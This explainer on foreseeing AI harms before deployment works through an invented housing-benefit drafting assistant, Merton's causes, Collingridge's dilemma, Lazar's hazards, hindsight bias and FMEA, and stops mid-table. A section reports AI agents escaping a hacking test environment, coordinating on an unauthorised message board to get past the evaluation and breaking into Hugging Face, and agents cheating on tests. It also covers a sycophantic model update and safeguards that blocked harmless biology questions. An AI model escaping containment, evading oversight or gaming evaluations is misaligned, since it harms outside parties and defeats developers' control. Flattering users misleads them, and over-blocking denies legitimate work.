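# Anticipating unintended consequences and failures of AI systems before deployment

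## What it means to anticipate an AI system's consequences

Before an AI system goes into use, the people building it can try to work out how it could fail, what harm it could do while working as planned, and whether anyone should build it at all. Engineers, futurists, ethicists and government analysts have developed methods for this work, many of them originally for other technologies. Organisations often do some of it in an impact assessment, which *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) defines as the systematic process of identifying an AI system's potential benefits, risks and mitigations.

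It helps to try all the methods on one case. The case used here is invented, including its numbers. A city's benefits office receives 50,000 applications for housing benefit a year and proposes to install an AI system, the benefits assistant, to draft the decisions. The assistant reads the application form, the accompanying payslips, tenancy agreement and bank statements, and the rules of the scheme. It then drafts a decision on whether the household qualifies and for how much a week, along with a letter giving the reasons. A caseworker checks the draft, corrects it where necessary and signs it; no decision takes effect without that signature. The result matters to everyone in the applicant's household, to the landlord waiting for the rent, and to the staff who hear appeals.

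Britain has a real system that somewhat resembles the invented one. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) describes a machine-learning model that flags possible fraud among requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. An employee decides every case the model flags, much as the caseworker does in the invented office, though the model doesn't draft anything.

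### Unintended does not mean unforeseen

An unintended consequence is any effect that a system's makers did not aim for, even if they expected it. An unanticipated consequence is one they did not expect. Writers on technology often treat the two as the same. *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology* (2026), for instance, defines unintended consequences as outcomes that are "unforeseen and undesired". In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews distinguishes them using the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness. The doctor does not want the drowsiness but knows it may well occur, and tells the patient not to drive.

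| | Foreseen | Unanticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The British model finds fraud about three times as effectively as random selection | The benefits assistant (invented): the city hopes for fewer appeals, nobody expects any change, and appeals fall because the letters explain the sums |
| Unintended | Anthropic's safety filters on Claude Fable 5 block harmless biology questions | A training reward at OpenAI fills ChatGPT's answers with goblins |

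Few effects are both intended and unanticipated, because it is hard to aim at something without expecting it at least a little. The only exceptions are intended effects that seemed very unlikely but happened anyway, and the futurists whose categories Andrews reports leave this combination out.

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was an entirely unanticipated consequence of its training. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and a reward signal meant to mark good answers also favoured metaphors about creatures. Mentions of "goblin" rose 175 percent after GPT-5.1 launched, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of mentions of the word, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

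Andrews describes futurists as trying to turn unanticipated effects of this kind into anticipated ones. Anticipating a harm does not by itself remove it, because someone still has to decide what to do about it, and sometimes they decide to accept the harm.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 expecting its safeguards to catch some harmless requests. It warned users of this at launch and said the safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average. The rate must have been much higher for biologists, because the model's classifiers (smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests) diverted almost every biology question to a less capable model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published that August, Anthropic wrote that it had known this would frustrate legitimate users and "chose to make this tradeoff". It reasoned that misuse in biology could be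 catastrophic, and that waiting for better filters would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. A retrained classifier then cut the biology diversions by about 85 percent, though it still caught professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

The blocked questions were an unintended consequence by the definition above, because Anthropic meant to block weapons work, not students revising for an exam. But "unintended" is an incomplete description of an effect that a company weighed and accepted. *Unintended by Design*, which traces the term back to the sociologist Robert Merton, criticises how people use it to dismiss ethical and political concerns. A developer can avoid that by stating the drawback in advance. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, for example, called asking users for ID a "privacy compromise for adults" and a "worthy tradeoff" four months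 before the company announced the rollout of its age checks in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

The British fraud model is a less comfortable case because claimants cannot switch to another provider. The Department for Work and Pensions found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff rejected the flagged requests of both groups at equivalent rates. It also flagged some age groups more often than the comparison group, and those flags were less often correct. Officials judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep the model running while they retrained it, noting that a person decided every flagged case and that the median delay for legitimate claimants was one day. From July 2025, the department was running the model knowing about these disparities, whether or not anyone had foreseen them at launch.

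### Failures and side effects

A system fails when it does not do what it should, and it has a side effect when it does what it should but also causes something its makers did not intend. If the benefits assistant misreads a weekly wage as a monthly one and drafts an award that is too high, that is a failure, and reading payslips more accurately would fix it. Now suppose every draft is correct, but each one also lists the household's income and debts on a single page that anyone in the office can open. This side effect takes away some of the privacy tenants had when the same facts were scattered over forty pages of documents, and greater accuracy would not restore it.

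In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) focus on failures. They define a mismatch as a gap between the performance a task requires and what a model can realistically achieve. For example, a voicemail transcript with a few wrong words is still useful, but a court transcript with the same errors is not. They collected 774 cases of AI applications, 261 of them harmful, and used them to develop seven charts for spotting mismatches while a system is still an idea. Because they selected the harmful cases for having a mismatch, the collection cannot show whether failures do more damage than side effects.

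Deliberate misuse is neither a failure nor a side effect in the ordinary sense. The philosopher Philip Brey includes it by distinguishing intended uses, unintended uses and collateral effects. Floridi and Strait (2020), in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, illustrate his scheme with powerful video-editing software. Its makers intend it for film professionals, but terrorists might use it for propaganda. If it becomes the industry standard while remaining expensive and hard to master, it could also shut low-income film-makers out of the trade, even if no one misuses it.

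Whether a problem is a failure or a side effect depends on what the makers wrote down as the system's job. A letter that applicants cannot understand is a side effect if the city's specification for the benefits assistant requires only correct decisions, but a failure if the specification also requires the decisions to be written in plain language.

### When foresight can still change the system

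An AI project typically moves from a proposal through data collection, training, testing and a pilot to deployment, when the system begins to work on real cases. Official schemes use other names for much the same sequence. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI system lifecycle*, part of an Australian government standard, groups design, data, training and evaluation under "Discover", followed by integration, deployment, monitoring and finally the system's retirement.

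At the proposal stage, the city can still change any part of the plan. It could have the assistant check forms for missing documents instead of drafting decisions, or it could drop the idea. Once the office has chosen ten years of old decisions as its data, the data will reflect the habits of the caseworkers who made them, though the office can still filter the data or find other data. Training builds those choices into the model. By the time of testing, the easiest changes left are to add warnings, revise instructions and limit which applications the assistant handles. A pilot in one district can show how caseworkers treat the drafts, and the city can still cancel the project afterward, but by then it has signed contracts and moved staff. After deployment, any harm falls on actual tenants.

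The goblins show how quickly a developer can lose an option. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature-words out of its training data. But according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees who tested the new model noticed the goblins immediately.

Most work on responsible AI has focused on the late stages of development. Saxena and colleagues observe that fairness toolkits, audits and "de-biasing" techniques mostly repair systems after a model exists, and that de-biasing can make matters worse when the data are badly skewed. But some flaws lie in the idea itself. Their example of an early-stage idea is a system that approves or denies public benefits by inferring fraud from credit reports and social media activity. Tuning the model would not change what the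 system infers or the data it uses. In child welfare, criticism of early tools for predicting maltreatment pushed developers to propose lower-risk, preventive systems instead.

One meeting at the start is not enough. *ECHO* (2025) points out that bias can enter through choices about data collection, modelling, evaluation or deployment. The Australian standard treats development as iterative, so a team may have to return to the requirements after a discovery at any stage. Acting early is also difficult because a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Floridi and Strait cite research by Katie Shilton which found that design teams usually need a finished prototype before they can begin an ethical evaluation, and by then the prototype has some of their values built into it.

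### Foresight, forecasts and tests

Foresight is structured work to find out what a planned system could cause, with or without probabilities. It might find, for example, that an assistant could misread weekly wages. A forecast states how likely or how frequent an outcome is, such as "The assistant will misread between 200 and 400 weekly wages in its first year", so that someone can later score it against what happened.

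Writers use "foresight" in different senses. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) follows the tradition in which foresight means considering a wider range of futures without estimating their probabilities. Andrews likewise contrasts it with prediction, which seeks the single most likely future. In research on business strategy, the word can mean nearly the opposite. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) defines strategic foresight as the ability to judge uncertain outcomes accurately before they unfold. It helps to check which sense a writer intends when they claim that a person or model has "good foresight".

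Tests of a finished model measure only behaviour that somebody has already thought to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard evaluations looked good and that users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It launched the update and began withdrawing it three days later. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had turned that foresight into a test that could block a launch. OpenAI had also not prioritised the fast-growing use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

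Foresight, forecasts and tests help answer three questions: what could happen, how likely it is, and whether to go ahead. Failure analysis, imagined disasters and scenarios mostly help with what could happen, and statistical methods help with how likely it is. Answering both questions doesn't settle whether to go ahead. Suppose the office learns that the assistant will misread one wage in a hundred. It could make caseworkers recheck every wage, or decline to install the system. Andrews calls the first approach risk management and the second precaution, and reports that some critics see little difference between them because both rest on the same analysis of risk. The choice still matters to tenants, because the assistant can misread their payslips only if the office installs it.

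### Where the methods came from

The oldest of the methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), comes from military reliability engineering. Engineers go through a design part by part and ask how each part could fail and what would follow. In *75 Years of FMEAs*, Barsalou (2024) dates the method to 1949 and notes that accounts of its origin conflict. Some credit Ford with creating it in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then. SAE International's *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1967), a recommended practice for engineers, already made it an integral part of early design, with updates as the design changed.

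Foresight analysis developed separately, from the 1950s, as a tool for government planning and business strategy. Foresight analysis and the innovation studies of the 1970s and 1980s led to several ways of studying future technology. One is technology assessment, the systematic attempt to foresee the effects of introducing a technology in every sphere it is likely to touch. Floridi and Strait describe four types, and the benefits office could try any of them. In classical assessment, a group of experts would write a report on the dangers and give it to the city council. In participatory assessment, tenants, landlords and caseworkers would help work out options for the council to choose from. In argumentative assessment, a public debate would continue for as long as the assistant was in development, and the design would be refined in response. In constructive assessment, tenants would help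 design the assistant from the start. There would be no final report, because supporters of this approach hold that nobody can determine objectively how a technology will affect society. A related approach, real-time technology assessment, uses surveys, polls and focus groups to give consumers a say in what developers make, and sometimes to track how moral opinion about the technology shifts.

Ethical foresight analysis, the name Floridi and Strait give to methods for anticipating ethical issues in particular, draws on all this. Their survey covers six approaches:

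- crowdsourced prediction, which includes prediction markets and Delphi, a way of polling experts anonymously over several rounds;
- technology assessment in the forms just described;
- ethical technology assessment, a continuing dialogue with developers around a checklist of nine concerns, such as privacy and the distribution of power;
- techno-ethical scenarios, which look far ahead and trace how a technology and people's moral views might change each other;
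- ETICA, a procedure for policymakers that collects known issues from the literature, ranks them and turns them into recommendations;
- Brey's anticipatory technology ethics, which examines a technology, the products made from it and the uses of those products at separate levels.

Floridi and Strait found weaknesses in all six methods. Few come with guidance on who inside a company should carry them out, and none can settle which ethical framework to apply. The methods also ignore who makes a product, although a dating app from Facebook raised questions about data from Facebook's other products that a small firm's app would not. They require time and openness, which companies racing to launch are reluctant to give. Floridi and Strait think technology assessment gives outsiders the clearest voice, but it works better for building ethical principles into a product than for discovering what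 might go wrong with it. One-off exercises tend to fail because their conclusions become outdated. Floridi and Strait, whose research had support from a Facebook grant, called for a new method suited to individual organisations, as part of a review that could lead a company to change or cancel a product.

Many methods exist for anticipating harmful consequences. Diefenbach, Stoll and Ullrich, in *Critical Foresight of Human-Computer Interaction*, counted 40 that people could use or adapt to identify those of new technology. Govers and colleagues started from 30 structured brainstorming methods and judged six suitable for assessing AI products. Evidence that the methods work is harder to find. Floridi and Strait judged the methods they considered by reasoning about how each one operates, without comparing its results with what later happened. Govers and colleagues note that companies already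 sell AI-assisted versions and that nobody has measured how these affect the quality of an assessment.

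## Can the consequences of an AI system be foreseen?

One possible explanation for the thin evidence is that foresight can't work, because a new technology's consequences are unknowable until people use it. Some critics of foresight come close to this view. Others think makers could foresee a good deal but mostly fail to look. Both groups can cite AI systems that surprised their builders, so surprises alone don't show which view is right.

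### Merton's five causes

*The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), by the sociologist Robert Merton, gives five causes of plans going astray. It covers deliberate action of every kind, even national planning. The benefits office could run into any of the five causes.

Ignorance is the obvious reason people fail to foresee consequences. The office could find out in an afternoon how many applicants receive weekly wages, but some ignorance is harder to fix. Merton pointed out that the same act can have different results, so even good records show only a range of possibilities. Other results depend on so many interacting circumstances that nobody could work them out. He also thought some ignorance was reasonable because people have to act before they know everything, just as the office has to pay people's rent before it can study every possible effect of a draft letter.

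People also make errors about things they could have known. Merton's main example is habit. People assume that an action that worked before will work again, and don't check whether circumstances have changed. Suppose the supplier's model did well at summarising planning applications for the same city. Staff may assume it can also handle housing benefit claims, even though these can include a payslip from a job that ended last month and planning applications don't contain such documents.

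Merton called his third cause the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that someone wants the immediate result so badly that they don't consider any others. For example, the manager of an office with a four-month backlog wants drafts, and may never ask how carefully a caseworker will read the sixtieth draft of the day, though it's easy to guess that their attention will have dropped by then.

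People may also disregard consequences when they act on a basic value because they feel the principle demands it. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic. Hard work and thrift made believers rich, and their wealth then made them less thrifty. The city might hold that every applicant has a right to full reasons, and so set out the household's income and debts in each letter. In a shared house, someone else could pick up the letter and read it.

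The last cause is public prediction itself, because people may respond to a prediction in ways that make it fail. Merton thought that Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers had helped to spread trade unions, which then slowed the process he had described. Similarly, if a local newspaper predicts that the assistant will wrongly refuse hundreds of families, caseworkers may start checking refusals twice, so that the families get their money.

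Of the causes on this list, only complexity limits what a team can foresee. Habit, haste and principle stop people from looking, and a team can correct for them by assigning someone to look. Merton also warned that when people judge the results afterwards, they change their account of their intentions to match what happened, like the rider who falls off his horse and claims he was dismounting. The office would therefore do well to write down what it wants from the assistant before switching it on.

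### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge was more interested in timing. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he described a dilemma that rests on two premises:

1. While a technology is new and easy to change, people don't know enough about its harms to justify controlling it.
2. By the time the harms are plain, changing the technology has become slow and expensive.

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, see policymakers facing the same bind with AI.

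The premise about early ignorance is too strong for a system like the benefits assistant. Although the technology is new, offices have drafted benefit decisions for decades, and their appeal records show where the decisions go wrong. The premise is more plausible for a general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT, whose makers were slow to prioritise its growing use for deeply personal advice. Developers can sometimes measure in advance how often a model will misbehave, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of.

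As for control, AI is easier to change than a motorway while the developer runs the model on its own servers. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update after three days. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and all that anyone needs to run it), people can keep copies and the developer can't recall them. In the benefits office, the model might be the easiest part to replace. After a few years with the assistant, the caseworkers who could draft a decision from a claimant's payslips may have left, and the city won't have trained any more.

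AI weakens both premises in some cases and strengthens them in others. Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can detect quickly and correct cheaply. For the benefits office, this might mean drafting a tenth of the applications by hand, 5,000 a year, so that staff keep the skill and the city can compare their drafts with the assistant's. The office would probably have to justify the added expense to a finance director.

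Cremer and Whittlestone propose watching for early warning signs, which they call canaries after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Experts list the milestones on the way to some large event, then diagram which milestones make others possible. The canaries are the milestones on which many others depend. Cremer and Whittlestone describe the method as a prototype and sketch how it could be used to anticipate harm to political systems from language models and progress towards machines that match human workers at every task. The method could ease Collingridge's dilemma by showing people when to pay attention, if the experts have picked the right event to worry about.

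### The argument that nobody can know

A sceptic can go further than Collingridge and argue as follows:

1. A system's effects on people depend on who uses it, for what purpose and in what setting.
2. Nobody has fixed those things before deployment.
3. So nobody can know the system's effects before deployment.

The effects of an AI system depend on how people use it. If a system wrongly drafts a refusal, the error does little damage in an office where caseworkers phone the applicant to check, but a lot in one where they sign the draft without checking. People also adapt to a system, and their changed behavior can affect what it does.

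AI systems differ in how far their use is fixed in advance. The benefits assistant will have one operator, one task and a rulebook. Even so, the city can't be sure how caseworkers will treat the drafts, or whether another department will ask for the data. The developer of a general chatbot knows far less about how it will be used. The chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, and the developer learns what they want mostly by watching what they do with it.

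The sceptical argument depends on the false assumption that you can't know any of a thing's effects until you know all the conditions it will meet, so its conclusion doesn't follow even where the use is open-ended. A locksmith who has no idea who will buy a lock can still tell that it opens with a hairpin. Similarly, the office can know before launch that any draft based on a misread wage will be wrong, and that a tenant's protection then depends on the caseworker's check. The argument does show that the office can't know whether installing the assistant will leave the city better off overall. Nor can any method of foresight remove a careful sceptic's weaker worry that the effects nobody can see might outweigh the ones on the list, and that a long list may give false comfort.

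In *If and Then* (2007), a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised writers who open with an "if" about some barely possible technology and continue with a "then" that seems to demand attention now. Along the way, they stop treating the technology as hypothetical. One of his examples is the argument that if medicine could ever abolish ageing, then withholding the treatment might amount to murder. Someone who forgets the "if" can easily go on to accuse anyone who doubts the research of complicity in deaths. Nordmann also thought of ethical concern as a scarce resource that people waste on remote possibilities.

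City councillors might begin by asking who would answer for wrong refusals if an AI could decide housing benefit claims without staff. Two meetings later, they might be debating legal liability as if the AI could already do this, though nobody has asked whether it can read a payslip.

Critics of AI ethics make three related charges. They say that people who anticipate consequences are technological determinists, who believe that a technology's internal properties determine its effects on society. They also say that warnings about AI's enormous power advertise the product (the historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype"), and that focusing on future harms draws attention away from present ones.

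### Lazar's reply

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI, answered these objections in 2025. He proposes asking what hazards and opportunities would arise under present institutions if AI systems gained plausible extensions of their current capabilities, and he gives up on predicting how things will turn out overall. A hazard in this sense makes a bad outcome more likely but not certain.

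Lazar confines the exercise to what he calls the "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they know about today's AI and today's society. If society can vary freely as well as the technology, there are too many possibilities to reason about, and nobody can change the design of an AI that is purely hypothetical.

Lazar illustrates this with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without direct supervision. They might stall for years because they are too unreliable, match a competent person at a computer, or far surpass one. His prediction doesn't depend on which of these happens, because agents extend the power of whoever controls them, and large platform companies already dominate the economy that the agents will enter. He therefore expects agents to push towards further concentration of power, though other people could resist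 this.

Lazar thinks anticipation is especially worthwhile under four conditions: the technology is advancing rapidly, little time may pass between a discovery and its wide use, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and someone can influence them beforehand. He admits that the second condition is contentious. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that technologies usually take a long time to spread from research into products and services, which would leave more time to wait and see. Lazar answers that companies can deliver a new model to billions of people in a software update, even if some industries lag behind.

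The benefits assistant meets all four criteria. Its supplier keeps releasing better models, and the office could switch the assistant on for every application in one day. A good draft gets the rent paid weeks earlier, while an eviction can follow from a bad one. The city writes the assistant's specification.

The charge of determinism doesn't apply to claims about hazards, which leave room for people to intervene and are useful only if they can. The argument from unsettled use doesn't apply either, because someone can claim that "if caseworkers stop checking, errors will reach tenants" without knowing whether caseworkers will stop checking.

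Nordmann's objection partly holds. Staying within the horizon rules out the immortality example, but people still have to decide where the horizon is. Lazar suspects that it includes AI capable of transforming nearly every sector of society, because he thinks such AI could plausibly arrive within a decade, would probably resemble today's systems and would enter a society much like today's. A reader who doubts this will think he has treated a possibility as a given. Lazar accepts that reasonable experts disagree.

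Lazar says that conditional projections cannot plausibly contribute to hype. This seems too quick, because salespeople and journalists often drop the conditions, however careful the philosopher who stated them. He also denies that attention to future harms must take away from attention to present ones, and calls that an empirical question. That may be true of public debate, but if an office has a single analyst and six weeks to report, each day spent on the assistant of 2035 leaves less time to read last year's appeals. A list of hazards also doesn't tell the analyst which of them to work on first.

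### Three earlier warnings

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a news story in plausible prose. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, and then released larger versions in stages. Two graduate students released their own replica in August. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Anyone could then have tried to flood the internet with GPT-2's text, but no documented wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed.

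OpenAI's warning looks like a false alarm about that particular model, but it held up better as a warning about language models in general. In 2024 OpenAI reported that covert influence operations, some from Russia, China and Iran, had used its models to write posts and comments, though they had not gained much of an audience. The warning gave no date or quantity, so people can judge it right or wrong.

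Some people expected synthetic content to overwhelm democratic institutions during the 2024 elections. That did not happen, but a milder fear came true in January, when voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the fact-checked misinformation on its services during that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They judged that people could have made content similar to the deceptive half cheaply without AI. This evidence covers only the tools and campaigns of 2024, so it is a weak guide to what better tools can do in later elections.

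Algorithmic discrimination is Lazar's own example of anticipation that worked. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* described how computer systems can discriminate, and a large literature followed. Lazar thinks that discriminatory machine learning has so far done less damage than a reader of that literature might have feared. He credits the researchers, who exposed the risk, proposed remedies and argued against deploying the worst systems. He may be right, but his explanation needs independent support, because someone whose warnings had been wrong could give the same one.

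*Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) tested face-analysis products from three companies. The products got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong up to 34.7 percent of the time, against at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year and found that all three companies had cut their error rate for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the original study, and found error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for the same group. This suggests that the three companies fixed the fault because the first study had pointed it out, although the comparison wasn't a randomised experiment.

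Warnings about discrimination did not always prevent it. Long after Friedman and Nissenbaum's article, the Dutch tax authority scored childcare benefit applications with a model that treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The wider scandal over parents whom the authority had wrongly accused of fraud led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021.

### Scoring a warning that people heeded

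Merton's self-defeating prediction makes all such cases hard to score. If people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the record shows a warning and no harm, just as it would if the warning had been baseless. Judging warnings only by the harms that occurred therefore counts the most useful ones as false alarms.

Suppose the benefits office lists 20 possible harms before launch and goes back to the list after a year. It acted on 11 of the warnings and ignored the other 9. The invented results look like this:

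| | Harm occurred | Harm did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| The office had a warning and acted | 2 hits (the remedy was too weak) | 9 averted harms or false alarms |
| The office had a warning and did nothing | 4 hits | 5 false alarms |
| The office had no warning | 4 misses | No way to count these |

If all nine doubtful cases were false alarms, only 6 of the 20 warnings (30 percent) were right. If all nine were averted harms, 15 (75 percent) were right. The share of real dangers that the office spotted also changes, from 6 out of 10 to 15 out of 19. Anyone reporting these results honestly would give both ends of each range and then try to narrow it.

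Records of near misses are the easiest way to check whether a warning was right after the office has acted on it. Say the office responded to the warning about weekly wages by adding a check that stops any draft based on a payslip covering less than a month. If the check stopped 300 drafts with the wrong income, the warning was right, even though no tenant received a wrong award. If it stopped none, the warning was a false alarm. The office could also withhold a remedy from one district and compare the results, but only for minor harms, since it would be exposing tenants to something it believed to be harmful.

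Warnings also need a date and a threshold. Without a date, it is unclear when to count a warning as a false alarm, and the five in the table might still come true in the second year. A warning as vague as "AI could harm tenants" can never be a false alarm, and it deserves no credit for that. The office should not aim for a perfect score either. A caseworker might spend an afternoon looking into a false alarm, while a family could lose its home because of a miss, so a list may still be good even if most of its warnings turn out to be wrong.

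The historical cases differ in how well they suit this sort of counting. The safeguard on GPT-2 lapsed and the feared harm still didn't come, so "false alarm" fits better than "averted harm". The face-analysis study had a comparison group in the two companies that nobody had tested before. The 2024 elections offer no comparison as clear, because platforms and governments took precautions in many places at once. Still, Kapoor and Narayanan found that the deceivers hardly needed AI, which suggests that the precautions weren't what prevented the feared harm.

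### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21 and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). People have since disagreed about whether OpenAI should have foreseen it.

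METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with the research group Redwood Research and published its findings in August. About 700 OpenAI agents attacked the company over six days, according to the summary of those findings in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, trying to work out how to get past the evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at the events of July 7 to 13.

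California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. The Attorney General also says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

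The lawsuit and METR's findings mostly concern different things, so they don't contradict each other. METR reconstructed what the agents did during one week in July. California's claims are about what the company knew before that week, and METR's account can't confirm or refute them.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, Boone reports. That may be a fair objection to suing only OpenAI, but if the labs had identified the problem before July, OpenAI could have foreseen it. There had been other cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. However, *Cyber attacks?* (Blanchette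 and Vaast, 2026), an opinion piece calling for more anticipatory thinking, describes agents exploiting tests in "unanticipated ways".

Both descriptions can be right, because whether the event was foreseeable depends on how specifically you describe it. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, concludes that earlier tests had led experts to expect this level of hacking ability, although the exact details would have been hard to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, could consistently take over a simulated corporate network. The institute estimated that the same attack would take human experts several working days.

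A model that can break into a company may never try, but there was also a small precedent for a model trying. Epoch AI recounts that the Institute accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking challenge, and the model responded by trying to get into the evaluation's own infrastructure. From this and the earlier finding about ability, an engineer could have inferred that a capable agent facing a hard test might attack something outside it. Hardly anyone could have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves on a message board and attack Hugging Face in particular. But OpenAI didn't need to predict that, because stronger isolation and closer monitoring might have protected Hugging Face along with every other possible target.

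Negligence law draws a similar line. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. California is suing under its public nuisance and unfair competition laws, but its claim of foreseeability is also about the kind of event, and on that reading it is plausible. "Entirely" goes further than the public evidence does. How far OpenAI itself had seen the danger depends on what its staff knew and wrote down before July 7. The think tank IAPS notes in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that media reports suggest someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to incidents of this sort. A dated, written warning would be stronger evidence than any reasoning after the fact.

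### Hindsight bias

Reasoning after the fact is suspect because of hindsight bias: people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) with an obscure war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Participants read a description of the conflict and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Those who hadn't been told the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34 percent on average. Those who had been told that the British won said the probability had been about 57 percent. People who were told a false result, such as a Gurkha victory, inflated the probability of that result instead.

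Hindsight also distorts people's memories of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had. An OpenAI engineer who now says "I always thought this could happen" may be sincere but mistaken.

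The experiment in Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) comes closest to the position of a court. Participants considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Among those who judged in advance, 24 percent thought it should. Others learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57 percent of them found the city negligent. Instructing people to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

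The effect is usually smaller than that. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies in 2004 and found a modest average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that people showed less hindsight bias after explaining how the opposite result could have come about. An investigator of the Hugging Face break-in could write out how the same tests might have ended with a blocked connection and a routine log entry.

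California may still be right. Hindsight bias distorts judgements, but it can't change test results that already existed. Epoch AI wrote knowing about the break-in, so readers should discount its view that the break-in was unsurprising. They needn't discount the earlier benchmark scores in the same way, although Epoch AI chose which ones to cite after it knew what to look for. Hindsight bias affects sceptics too. After the 2024 elections passed without a catastrophe, it became easy to believe that the fears had always been silly.

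To make its decisions easier to judge later, the benefits office could date its list of hazards before launch, give each a rough probability and store the list where nobody can edit it. The list should include the hazards the office decided to ignore, with its reasons. Lawyers may advise against keeping such a record because tenants could use it in court.

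## Failure mode analysis and hazard analysis

Someone has to find the hazards before the benefits office can date a list of them and lock it away. Two methods from safety engineering can help. One is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the part-by-part method from military engineering. The other is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which analysts start from the harms they want to avoid and ask how the people and machines in control could cause them, even when every part works.

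### Filling in an FMEA

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out the steps of an FMEA roughly as follows:

1. List the functions of the system, or the steps of the process.
2. List the failure modes of each function, meaning the ways it could go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 (least severe) to 10 (most severe).
4. Identify the cause and score how likely the failure is to occur, from 1 (least likely) to 10 (most likely).
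5. Identify the controls that could reveal the failure and score detection, from 1 (most likely to be detected) to 10 (least likely).
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number, and recommend remedies, starting with the highest numbers.

The detection scale is easy to misread, because a high score means that the failure is hard to detect. Three rows for the benefits assistant might look like this, with invented scores for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D):

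| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Control | S | O | D | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
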